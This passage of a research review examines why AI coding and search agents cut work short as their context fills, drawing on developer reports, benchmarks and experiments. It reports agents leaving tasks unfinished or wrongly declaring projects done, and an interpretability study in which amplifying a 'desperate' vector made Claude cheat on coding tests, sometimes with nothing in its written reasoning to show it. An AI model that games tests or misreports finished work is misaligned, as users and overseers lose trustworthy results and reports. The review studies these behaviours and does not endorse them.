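Instructions that accompany a count can produce the same behaviour. The Claude Code plugin instructs the model to suggest a fresh session for substantial new work once the window is 80% full, and to wrap up once it is 90% full. An agent that wraps up at that point is following instructions, so its behaviour reveals little about how it would respond to the percentage alone.

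### Does a budget signal improve results?

The most careful measurements concern tool calls rather than tokens. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents separate limits on searches and page visits. Their Budget Tracker adds a note after every tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. They limited calls because it is hard to know in advance how many tokens a multi-step task should take.

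With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker improved average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) and three sets of questions. Some of these gains are about as large as the variation between runs, but chance alone is unlikely to produce gains in all nine combinations.

Liu and colleagues also varied the limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online:

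| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Page visits | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| No tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Without the tracker, the agent made about 14 searches whether it was allowed 30 or 100. Liu and colleagues attribute this to agents stopping when they think their answer is good enough or they get stuck, unaware that they have calls left. They emphasise that the agent with the tracker matched the accuracy of the 100-call agent without it at 31% lower cost. When both agents were limited to 10 calls, however, the one with the tracker cost 31% more because it used more of its allowance.

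The tracker's advantage on BrowseComp was also similar at both ends of this range, at 2.5 points with a limit of 10 calls and 2.0 points with a limit of 100. So these figures don't show that the tracker helps more when the budget is larger, although Liu and colleagues report that the agent with the tracker kept improving beyond 100 calls while the agent without it levelled off.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the numbers, because the tracker also gives the model advice on how to use tools at different budget levels, and each note includes an instruction to make the best use of its resources. Even if the numbers caused the improvement, the agent may have needed only the limit, stated once, because it could have counted its own calls, which are separate items in the transcript. To separate these effects, one could compare the full tracker with the same advice without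 numbers, the limit alone, and a false count.

A larger system from the same work, which uses the remaining budget to plan searches and check answers, reached 24.6% on BrowseComp. Most of its advantage seems to come from the planning, the checking and the extra attempts. Accuracy was 18.7% when the system stopped at the first verified answer, and 14.6% when it also lacked planning and checking, the same as with the tracker alone.

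*ContextBudget* (2026) describes search agents trained by reinforcement learning to manage their context under a token budget, and reports clear improvements on browsing tasks and on prompts with several questions. This training also teaches an agent what to keep and discard, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of telling it how many tokens remain. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a comparison of the same agent with and without that information.

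### Self-reports from a model that has been given the answer

Suppose that just after a tool call, a user asks Claude Haiku 4.5 how many tokens it has left, and it correctly answers 165,000. The model could have copied this number from the preceding line, so its accuracy is no evidence that it can sense its position. The same is true of any agent whose harness supplies a count.

Asking later is a little more informative. In the third row of the session above, a model that copied the latest figure would answer 165,000, while one that allowed for the text since then would answer about 156,000. To give the second answer, the model would only have to estimate the length of the last 9,000 tokens, which it could do from the visible text.

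Similar caution applies to models' explanations of how they use a count. The plugin's developer quotes Claude as saying that it bases its decisions on the estimate of remaining tool calls. That may be true, but Claude could equally have produced a plausible account of why such a number would be useful. One could check by changing only that estimate and seeing whether the agent's choices change.

Training a model with a token countdown could also affect how it behaves without one. The model may learn that long sessions end at a limit, and perhaps that the limit is usually 200,000 tokens. If a developer then ran it without a countdown in a window of a million tokens, it might start to wrap up after 180,000 and explain that it was running out of room. It would sound as if the model had sensed how much context remained, but it would be relying on the limit it learned in training.

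Claude Fable 5 is a possible case. It doesn't receive Anthropic's automatic count, and Anthropic says that a countdown "most often" triggers the model's concern about context, which implies that the concern sometimes appears without one. Anthropic hasn't explained what causes the concern in those sessions, and the model could have learned something similar from human writing about deadlines. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, one with a countdown and one without, then run both without a countdown and see which cuts its work short more often.

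## Developer reports of agents that rush as context fills

On 29 September 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cognition published *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5: Lessons and Challenges*, about adapting its coding agent, Devin, to the new model. Cognition reported that the model hurried as its context window filled, and called this "context anxiety". The name seems to have spread from there. It refers to a model's tendency to cut its work short or give up because it treats its tokens as nearly used up, and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

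Most later reports also come from developers describing their own products. They rarely include rates or comparisons, but together they are fairly good evidence that the behaviour is real and that a stated limit can cause it.

### What Cognition saw in Devin

In the *Fortune* article ‘I think you’re testing me’, Nolan (2025) reports Cognition's findings about Sonnet 4.5. As the model approached its context limit, it started to summarise its work unprompted and made decisions faster in order to finish. It took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave these wrong estimates very precisely. It also wrote notes and summaries for its own later use, especially towards the end of the window.

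Cognition concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was the first model to be aware of its context window. How much awareness this behaviour required depends on what text the model received. Anthropic's servers give Sonnet 4.5 a running token count, but Nolan doesn't mention that count or any other figures in Devin's prompts. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, writes that Cognition tested the model in the few days before its release, so some of the testing may have used a version without the count.

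If the count was there, the low estimates are puzzling. Copying the latest figure would give a number that was right or slightly too high. To get a number that was too low, the model would have to overestimate the length of the recent text, assume a smaller limit than the real one, or ignore the count. The precision of the estimates doesn't show which of these happened, since models in the tests by Shao and colleagues also gave exact-looking numbers that were wrong.

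Despite the rushing, Sonnet 4.5 was a better model for Devin overall. Marcu reports that planning improved by 18% and scores on complete tasks by 12%.

### Why raising the limit is informative

Cognition used reminders in its prompts to counter the rushing. It also turned on the beta version of Anthropic's million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. According to Cognition, the model then behaved normally and stopped taking shortcuts.

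Suppose Devin has used 180,000 tokens under each arrangement:

| | Ordinary window | Million-token window with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Tokens left before the harness steps in | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens left according to the window's limit | 20,000 | 820,000 |

Both cases have the same amount of text and the same true amount of room, and only the nominal limit differs. If the model rushes in only one case, neither its position in the context nor the difficulty of handling 180,000 tokens can explain the difference.

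It is unclear how the larger limit affected the model. The request header that switches it on is outside the text that the model processes, so something else must also have changed. The most likely change is in Anthropic's own count, which would have given the total as 1,000,000 tokens instead of 200,000. Anthropic may also have served long-context requests with a slightly different configuration of the model, which happened to rush less. Cognition's explanation that the model thought it had plenty of room fits the first possibility, but a proper test would have changed only the stated total.

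The remedy also works by giving the model wrong information about how much context remains. At 190,000 tokens, the model would have no reason to save its notes, even though the harness was about to intervene. Cognition's researchers wrote that they now had to plan for when the model would summarise on its own and when they needed to step in. The cap may also have been meant to save money. The blogger Simon Willison lists the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 at $3 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $6 for longer ones.

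### Anthropic's context resets

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own work. In an engineering post about building applications over several hours, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up prematurely as it approached what it took to be its limit. Compaction wasn't enough to fix this, so the harness used context resets:

1. The agent's progress and the next steps go into a handover document.
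2. The harness clears the context window completely.
3. A new agent starts with the handover document and continues the work.

Compaction wasn't enough, even though it frees most of the window. A model that responded only to its true remaining context should have gone back to working normally. Anthropic's explanation is that compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. A summary might repeat the model's earlier remarks about running out of room, and it shows that the session has already been long. Either could lead the model to wrap up again, even if it had no estimate of its position in the window.

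Anthropic describes loss of coherence in a full context window as a separate problem from rushing. Resets help with both, so their success doesn't show how much of the poor performance came from rushing.

When Anthropic moved to Claude Opus 4.5, it dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. The engineering post says that the new model "largely removed" the behaviour, but two later Anthropic accounts, *Scaling Managed Agents* and *Agent Harness Design* (2026), say that it was gone and that the resets had become "dead weight". All three accounts seem to draw on the same project, so they amount to one report that the problem disappeared.

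The change may be due to better training for long tasks, or to the lack of an automatic token count. Anthropic's current documentation doesn't list Opus 4.5 among the models that receive this count. If Opus 4.5 never received it, Anthropic changed the model and removed the count at the same time. Separating the two effects would require running Opus 4.5 with the count or Sonnet 4.5 without it.

Anthropic tested its models on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, with various token budgets for work that continued through compaction. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% accuracy whatever the budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic presents the result as evidence that newer models are better at choosing what to remember, and poor summaries could explain Sonnet 4.5's flat score. The flat score is also consistent with early stopping, because a model that wraps up early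 would not benefit from a larger budget.

Anthropic later simplified its harnesses in other ways that had little to do with rushing. With Opus 4.6, it stopped dividing the work into short stages because the newer model could stay coherent for longer. In one run without these stages, the model spent more than two hours building a music program. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) also reports removing over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for more advanced models.

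### Claude models in 2026

The behaviour has become rarer in Claude models but probably hasn't disappeared. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5, a countdown can occasionally trigger concern about context in the model. The guide also describes another kind of early stopping, in which the model announces its next step without taking it or asks for permission it doesn't need. A user who finds a task half done could easily mistake this for context anxiety, but the guide doesn't connect it with token limits.

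Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* no longer lists concern about context among the behaviours that developers should expect. However, its recommended prompt for long tasks includes the sentence "Do not stop because the context or session is long," which the equivalent prompt for Fable 5 didn't contain. Anthropic may have added it because some sessions still ended early for that reason, or as a precaution.

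By late November 2026, Anthropic's general guide listed "finishing long tasks" as a point to watch for Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and "early stopping in long agent prompts" for Haiku 5.5. The list didn't attribute either to context limits.

Cognition's public statements about Claude have changed too. The full title of Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* says that Cognition trusts Claude Fable 5 "to work through the night". The story is promotional, and a night's work can span many context windows, so an agent could still rush as each one fills.

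### Other developers' models

The best recent evidence on other companies' models comes from an NVIDIA experiment described in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026). The experiment gave four models a tool for replacing parts of their history with summaries, a live display of how full the context was, an instruction to consider compacting only at 85%, and a warning when they came close to the limit. The tasks were 90 questions about US government finances, which required searching many documents, and 22 data-science competitions.

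In runs with a limit of 64,000 tokens, the researchers followed each model from its first warning until it compacted its context or gave a final answer. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and answered, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted and kept going. Across all the limits tested, Opus 5.5 used the compaction tool in 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the others.

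This resembles what Cognition saw in Devin, except that the behavior didn't depend on Opus 5.5 misjudging its remaining context. The warning was accurate, and the model wrapped up instead of making room. At tight limits, it scored lower than when the harness compacted automatically. A fallback in the harness, which deleted the oldest text whenever a request was too long, could have caused some of that loss. GPT-6.1 Sol gained the most from managing its own context. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, its score on the finance questions rose from 21% to 56%.

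Devoto and colleagues use "context anxiety" for a different behaviour, compacting the context while there is still plenty of space. They adopt the term from Igbinedion and colleagues, who studied models that misjudge their remaining tokens on puzzles. When they removed the instruction to wait until 85%, three of the models compacted much earlier. The table gives the median share of the context in use at the first compaction:

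| Model and limit | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 128,000 tokens | 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 256,000 tokens | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 128,000 tokens | Almost never compacted | 16% |

The models presumably still had the live display, so losing count would not explain why they compacted early. Devoto and colleagues suggest that training was the cause, noting that Kimi K3's training penalised overly long attempts. A model trained this way might keep its context short however much room it has.

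Compacting early can save tokens without lowering scores. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Kimi K3 processed 41% fewer input tokens when it managed its own context, and scored 43% compared with 41% under automatic compaction. But at limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than they did under automatic compaction when they weren't told when to compact. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss. The benchmarks are small, so these differences are rough.

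### Unfinished work with other causes

Complaints from users of coding agents are harder to interpret because the harness can cause the same symptoms. In *Context keeps summarizing at 10-20% of total context window*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes agents that summarised their context while most of the context window was still free. This happened with several models, including GPT-5.5 and Cursor's own Composer 2.5, so the cause was more likely the harness than any one model.

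In another thread, *Agents doing weird things since Mon-Tues 9-10th?*, a user reports agents that skipped items on their task lists and made up new goals. A reply attributes this to summaries that lose important context in long chats. An agent whose summary omits a task will leave it undone, which can look like rushing.

*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode's summary of an Anthropic post about tasks that span several sessions, describes two ways agents fail. Some agents saw the progress that earlier ones had made and wrongly declared the whole project finished. Others attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway through. The second failure is the opposite of rushing, and it suggests that agents don't reliably plan around the context they have.

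Developers see far more long sessions than most researchers do, so their reports are good evidence that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. The reports can also show that a remedy helps in a particular product. But they can't show how common the behaviour is, partly because developers rarely write about sessions that end normally. They are also weak evidence about causes, since developers often change several things at once. Cursor, for instance, spends weeks customising its harness for each model, so if its agents behave differently after a change of model, the new harness could be the cause.

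### Competing explanations

The main explanations for rushing make different predictions about two changes to the harness:

| Explanation | The stated limit rises, but use stays the same | The harness hides the count |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds to a supplied count | Less rushing | Less rushing |
| Training made the model brief in general | No change | No change |
| The model assumes a limit learned from text | Less rushing, if it accepts the new figure | No change |
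| Quality declines on long inputs | No change | No change |

The reports best fit the explanation that agents rush in response to a supplied count of remaining tokens. Cognition saw less rushing when it raised the context limit, and Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown from Fable 5. But a low count leads a model to wrap up only if the model has learned to treat it as a reason to finish.

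That response probably comes from training. Anthropic has said that it trained Claude to use the count, although the aim was for Claude to keep working until the end of the task. Responding to Cognition's post, Kellogg (2025) guesses in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* that Anthropic trained Claude Code's habits into the model. Claude Code compacts its history, and Sonnet 4.5 similarly summarised its own work as the window filled. A general tendency to be brief, like the one Zavidnyi and colleagues produced with hidden caps, explains Devin's behaviour less well because it should have persisted when Cognition switched to the larger window.

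The model's precise but wrong estimates could come from imitation, if it had learned a smaller limit from older text about language models. Newer models' training data may also include descriptions of context anxiety itself, since accounts of Claude wrapping up near its limit are now easy to find online. There is no direct evidence that either kind of text has affected an agent's behaviour.

An ordinary decline in performance on long inputs is the weakest explanation for what Cognition saw, because the company's remedy didn't reduce the amount of text. Such a decline also doesn't necessarily make a model finish early. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) describes four ways long contexts go wrong, including when an error enters the context and the model keeps returning to it. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing a Pokémon game and wrongly concluded that it needed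 tea, an item required only in a later version of the game, and it spent many hours looking for it.

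## Experiments on models that give up citing token limits

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion and colleagues tried to measure how often models give up for lack of tokens, and whether mistaken beliefs about tokens cause this. They used a puzzle whose answer has a known length. Some models often said the answer would be too long to write, and then failed. But the evidence that misjudging tokens caused those failures is weak. The few experiments that changed only the stated token limit have found little sign of models giving up.

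### A puzzle with an answer of known length

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must move the n − 1 disks above it to the spare peg, and must later move them all back on top. The number of moves is therefore

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 4,095 with 12. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves without changing the method, so a model may have the right method for a large puzzle and still fail to write out the solution.

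In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models chose to stop, quoting one that wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." At Lawsen's figure of 10 tokens per move, nine disks need only about 5,000 tokens, so no token limit forced the models to stop. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models succeeded with 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

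Long answers also fail because small errors accumulate. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will write a perfect 8-disk answer 77% of the time, a 10-disk answer 36% of the time and a 12-disk answer 2% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this by asking models for the first part of a 10-disk solution, and found that accuracy fell with length about as much as expected if random errors were accumulating. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no response to the puzzle reached the 30,000-token limit, so a shortage of tokens was not the main obstacle there either.

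### Six models and their remarks

Igbinedion and colleagues gave six reasoning models 30 problems at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks, and analysed 1,585 responses. Other language models read the reasoning and counted remarks that the final answer would be too long or impractical to write out.

The study divides failures into "anxiety-driven" ones, in which the model abandons the task and claims to lack room, and "capability-driven" ones, in which it tries and gets the answer wrong. But the judges' instructions cover only the model's remarks, so a model that complained about the length and then attempted the full list could have been counted as an anxiety-driven failure.

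The last column below multiplies each model's share of anxiety-driven failures by its overall failure rate, to give a rough share of all attempts.

| Model | Failures classed as anxiety-driven | Approximate share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 14% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 3% |
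| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose behaviour in Devin led to the term "context anxiety", ranks near the bottom. This doesn't contradict Cognition's report, because Cognition watched the model as a long session filled its window, whereas this study used a short prompt that left the window almost empty. The study measures how models judge the length of an answer, which has little to do with whether they can tell their position in the context.

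### Some of the answers did not fit

Igbinedion and colleagues write that every problem was well within the models' output limits. Their appendix contradicts this for Claude. One move takes about 13 tokens with the other models' tokenizers but about 25 with Claude's, so a 12-disk answer needs:

4,095 × 13 ≈ 53,000 tokens for the other models

4,095 × 25 ≈ 102,000 tokens for Claude

Both Claude models had an output limit of 64,000 tokens. If either declined to write out the 12-disk answer because it wouldn't fit, it was right. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had limits of 60,000, which left less than 7,000 tokens for reasoning if reasoning counted towards the limit, as it usually does. R1 used more than that on competition mathematics in tests by Marjanović and colleagues.

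The published accuracy figures also look unreliable for 12 disks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is listed at 2%, which should be impossible if a correct answer exceeds the limit by 38,000 tokens. A score of 2% is also impossible on 30 problems, because one success would be 3.3%.

The smaller puzzles are better evidence. A 10-disk answer needs about 13,000 tokens, or 26,000 for Claude, which is far below every model's limit, yet accuracy ranged from 3% to 22%. Any claim that this answer would exceed the model's limit was false. But the judges also counted remarks that a full list would be impractical, and those could be reasonable because users may not want to read 1,023 moves.

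### How reliable is the detector?

Three people labelled 50 of the reasoning traces to check the judges. They agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa between their consensus and the combined judges was 0.42. Compared with that consensus, the judges wrongly flagged 21.2% of the traces without such remarks and missed 20.0% of those with them.

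These error rates are hard to reconcile with the main results. At a false-positive rate of 21.2%, the judges would have flagged about a fifth of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures even if it had never mentioned length, but they flagged only 5.1%. The error rate must therefore vary a lot between models or puzzle sizes, which makes comparisons between models less certain. The paper is also inconsistent about who did the judging. The method section describes a panel, but according to an appendix, a single judge produced the main results and a panel of six was a later check. Members of that panel agreed with each other 77.9% of the time.

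Labelling errors probably don't explain the large differences between models, since random errors couldn't easily produce a gap as wide as the one between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Do models overestimate the tokens they need?

Igbinedion and colleagues propose that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens the answer will take. They measured this with a ratio:

T = estimated tokens / actual tokens

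They also replaced the most extreme 1% of values at each end with less extreme ones. The 24% overestimate and 19% underestimate mentioned earlier correspond to average ratios of about 1.24 for responses with remarks about length and 0.81 for the others.

The timing of the estimate is a problem for this explanation. The experimenters asked for it after the model had finished, by giving the model its own solution and telling it to count the tokens. Estimating the length of a finished answer is different from predicting how long the work will take, and a later estimate can't have caused an earlier decision to stop. At best, the estimate reflects a general tendency to overestimate that the model already had before it started.

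Giving up could have produced the high ratios. Suppose a model writes 100 of the 1,023 moves for 10 disks and adds that the pattern continues. The instructions for the estimate describe the task as counting the tokens "required to output the solution", so the model might estimate the length of the full solution. The ratio would then be about 10, even if the estimate was accurate. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

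Forecasts that models make during a task tend to err in the other direction. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models on four kinds of task, including software repair and a block-pushing puzzle. They then replayed each recording and asked the model at every step how much more it would need to finish, or whether finishing had become impossible. The models estimated tokens for three of the tasks, and money, time and storage space for the fourth, a warehouse simulation.

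In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. These models were too slow to recognise a hopeless task, whereas Igbinedion and colleagues' explanation requires models to conclude too early that a task is hopeless. The tasks differ enough that both findings could be right, but models clearly do not overestimate their needs in general.

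### Accuracy and length

Igbinedion and colleagues estimated the effect of the remarks on accuracy with a regression that compares responses from the same model to puzzles with the same number of disks. Responses with remarks were 15.3 percentage points less accurate. Correct answers with remarks were about 2,300 tokens longer than those without, an increase of 54% over the regression's baseline.

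The comparison controls for model and puzzle size, but it doesn't show that worry about length lowered accuracy. An answer that stops after 100 moves with a remark about length is automatically wrong, so part of the gap follows from how the study defines the two variables. The remark could also be a symptom of failure, since a model that has lost track of the disks and can't continue might write that the list is too long.

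Failed responses that mentioned token limits used more tokens than failed responses that didn't. This doesn't support the suggestion by Igbinedion and colleagues that models citing the limits stop before making a genuine attempt. Puzzle size could explain the difference, since larger puzzles attract more of these remarks and may also take more reasoning.

In the study's second task, models had to find the shortest path across a grid. Accuracy was again lower when the reasoning contained remarks about length. But correct answers with such remarks were shorter than those without, the opposite of the Tower of Hanoi result. The paper nevertheless describes the two tasks' results as similar. The largest grid needed at least 24 moves, each written as one short line, for a total of roughly a hundred tokens. Igbinedion and colleagues estimated about 7,000 tokens because they assumed the model would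 redraw the grid after every move, which their prompt didn't require.

### Training a model not to give up

An intervention can test a causal claim better than a regression can. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no detected remarks about length. The solutions came from stronger models and from the model itself. They trained it only on the reasoning, so it did not practise the lists of moves directly.

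As a control, they trained a second copy on the same amount of data drawn from all correct solutions, with or without remarks. To test whether the training carried over to new sizes, they trained on even numbers of disks and tested on odd ones. They also tested the model on grids, which the training data didn't include. The table gives their percentages as problems solved out of 30.

| Test | Original model | Trained without remarks | Trained on all correct solutions |
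|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 × 9 grid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain of 6.6 percentage points on five disks amounts to two problems, which could easily be chance. The improvement on the smallest grid is larger, but most of it also appeared in the control, so it probably came from training on correct reasoning of any kind. The filter's clearest effect is on five disks, where the control got much worse and the filtered model did not. Filtering may have helped by removing remarks about length, or by changing the mix of teacher models and puzzle sizes in the examples.

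Detected remarks fell from 5% to 2% of responses on three disks, from 28% to 12% on five, and from 63% to 34% on seven. Some drop was likely regardless of why the model failed, because it was imitating reasoning without such remarks. The seven-disk result is the most useful because the remarks disappeared from nearly a third of the responses, but the model solved only one more problem. If worry about length had been stopping a model that could otherwise solve the puzzle, accuracy should have risen much more. A seven-disk answer is only 127 moves, or about 1,700 tokens.

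The fine-tuned model became more persistent, writing up to 38,000 tokens even when its answer was wrong. Training can therefore change how readily a model stops, which fits the evidence from hidden training caps. But persistence alone did little to improve accuracy on the harder puzzles.

### Changing the stated limit but not the task

A more direct test is to give a model the same task with and without a stated limit. Nabi, Alam and colleagues did this in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), using a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. The agent had to repair small programs, and after each attempt the harness reported how many tests the new version had passed. The main experiment used each of 136 programs four times, with a budget of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

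The design separated stating the budget from enforcing it, and included a placebo sentence of similar length that mentioned automated evaluations but not tokens.

| Sentence in the prompt | Does the harness enforce the budget? | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% |
| States the budget | No | 76.5% |
| None | Yes | 53.5% |
| Neutral sentence | Yes | 60.7% |
| States the budget | Yes | 57.9% |

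The first two rows are the closest test of giving up. The budget was not enforced in either group of runs, so both had the same room, but one group's instructions made the budget look very small. If a small stated budget made the agent give up, fewer repairs should have succeeded in that group. Instead, the success rate was 2.9 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 5.1 (the table shows a difference of 3.0 because of rounding).

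In the enforced rows, stating the budget seemed to help by 4.4 points compared with no sentence, but the neutral placebo sentence helped by 7.2, so the number itself added nothing. The difference between stating the budget and the placebo was −2.8 points, with an interval from −6.2 to 0.7. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the difference was −4.2, which suggests that stating the budget slightly hurt performance. A countdown after every attempt (58.0%) did no better than an unrelated line repeated at the same points (58.7%).

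The agent had little chance to give up, because this harness kept requesting new versions until one passed, the run reached a limit, or the agent sent three replies without code. An agent that can declare its own work finished, like Devin, might respond differently to the same sentence. Nabi and colleagues caution that results could differ with frontier models or larger software projects.

The blog post *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* describes a smaller test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that Cognition used. The model was told that about 500 tokens remained when there was room for 8,000. All 50 responses still passed the blogger's automatic correctness checks, which looked for required words and code patterns. On a task with separate sections for planning and code, the ratio of plan length to code length was 35% lower than in the control. So the false budget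 made the model briefer in one respect but didn't make it give up. When responses were capped at 250 tokens and the prompt didn't mention the cap, 82% were cut off, as one would expect if the model couldn't detect the cap.

The same test included conditions that filled the context without stating a budget. About 150,000 tokens of irrelevant text didn't reduce correctness. After 15 pre-written exchanges about coding, however, only 10% of attempts to write new code from a specification passed. Attempts often failed because the model described its tests in prose instead of writing runnable ones. How full the window was can't easily explain this pattern, but the model may have copied the format of the earlier exchanges. Each combination had only five or ten runs, so the result is weak evidence at best.

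Experiments on longer agent tasks have not separated the effect of displaying a limit from the effect of enforcing it. Devoto and colleagues ran the same tasks with context budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, but the harness enforced every budget it displayed. When a model did worse with a small budget, the cause could have been the displayed figure, the loss of text, or both.

### Stopping when nobody has set a limit

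Agents also stop early on unfinished work when they have no budget to cite. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had coding agents write programs that play games such as StarCraft II, with no stated budget or deadline, and let the agents decide when to finish. Some stopped after their own tests showed that the program worked. Others stopped without ever seeing such a result, and how much text they had processed by then depended mainly on the model.

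The typical amount ranged from about 102,000 input tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. For six of the seven models tested on several games, the medians for different games were within 15% of each other. Sessions with the same model and game varied by a factor of two or three, so the agents weren't stopping at a fixed token count. Most stopped before their context was full enough for the harness to compact it.

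Huang and Xiao call these amounts "transcript budgets" but stress that the term only describes the pattern. Each model could have learned the usual session length from training, or could tend to run out of new ideas after a certain amount of work. The harness may also matter, because the Claude and GPT models used different ones. Whatever the cause, an agent can have a characteristic stopping point without any belief about a token limit. GPT-6 Astra had no such measurable point, since all 14 of its voluntary stops came after its tests showed success.

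### "Desperation" inside Claude

Anthropic has looked for internal states that might accompany a shortage of tokens. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They had the model write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, and averaged its hidden states over the stories for each emotion. They then subtracted the mean across all emotions from each average to get a direction for that emotion, which they call an emotion vector. Finally, they measured how strongly the model's hidden states pointed along these vectors in other text.

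Sofroniew and colleagues give an example from a long Claude Code session. With several tasks still to do, the model's reasoning included the line "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient." At that point the "desperate" vector became more active and the "happy" vector less so. The researchers suggest that the model associates token limits with negative reactions, but they stress that such representations don't imply that the model feels anything.

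The researchers chose this single passage as an illustration, and they had no comparison session. The token count appears in the model's own reasoning, so the passage isn't evidence that the model sensed how full its window was. The vectors respond to the meaning of numbers in general. In another test, changing only the dose in a question about a painkiller changed the vectors' activity. The words "501k tokens" next to a list of unfinished tasks could have a similar effect, and might even if the count were false.

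The same study shows that the "desperate" vector can change behaviour, though in a different situation. The experimenters gave the model coding tasks with tests it could not pass without cheating, and added or subtracted the vector as it worked. The model cheated in about 5% of attempts when the vector was strongly suppressed and about 70% when it was strongly amplified. In some cases the written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. A detector that searches for worried remarks, like the one in *Lost in Context*, would miss such cases.

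The published experiments didn't amplify or suppress the vector while the model was short of tokens, so it is unknown whether the vector contributes to the model wrapping up early. One could replay the Claude Code session with the count changed to 50,000 and see whether the vector's activity fell. A second run could keep the original count but suppress the vector, to see whether the model finished more of its tasks.

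## Telling inference from cues apart from access to internal position

A model with no token count in its context could estimate its position correctly from an internal record or from the visible text, and a correct estimate alone doesn't show which it used. Researchers who study models' self-reports have proposed criteria for separating the two and applied them to other internal states.

### What a report has to satisfy

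Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets out four criteria in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A model's description of an internal state demonstrates introspective awareness if it meets all of them:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description.
- Internality: the influence runs inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written and can read back.
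- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers that it is in the state, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

In Lindsey's example of the last criterion, researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while they stimulate neurons that push it to say "love". The model answers that it is thinking about love. But it may have started the sentence in the usual way and then written the word it was already inclined to write, without registering the inclination beforehand.

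The accuracy of a model's stated context position is easy to check against the provider's token count. Grounding requires that changing the model's internal record of position, while leaving the text unchanged, changes the position it states. Lindsey's internality criterion rules out inference from the model's own output, but a model can also judge length from input such as documents and tool results, which make up much of a long context. For context position, the criterion has to be extended to rule out inference from any visible text.

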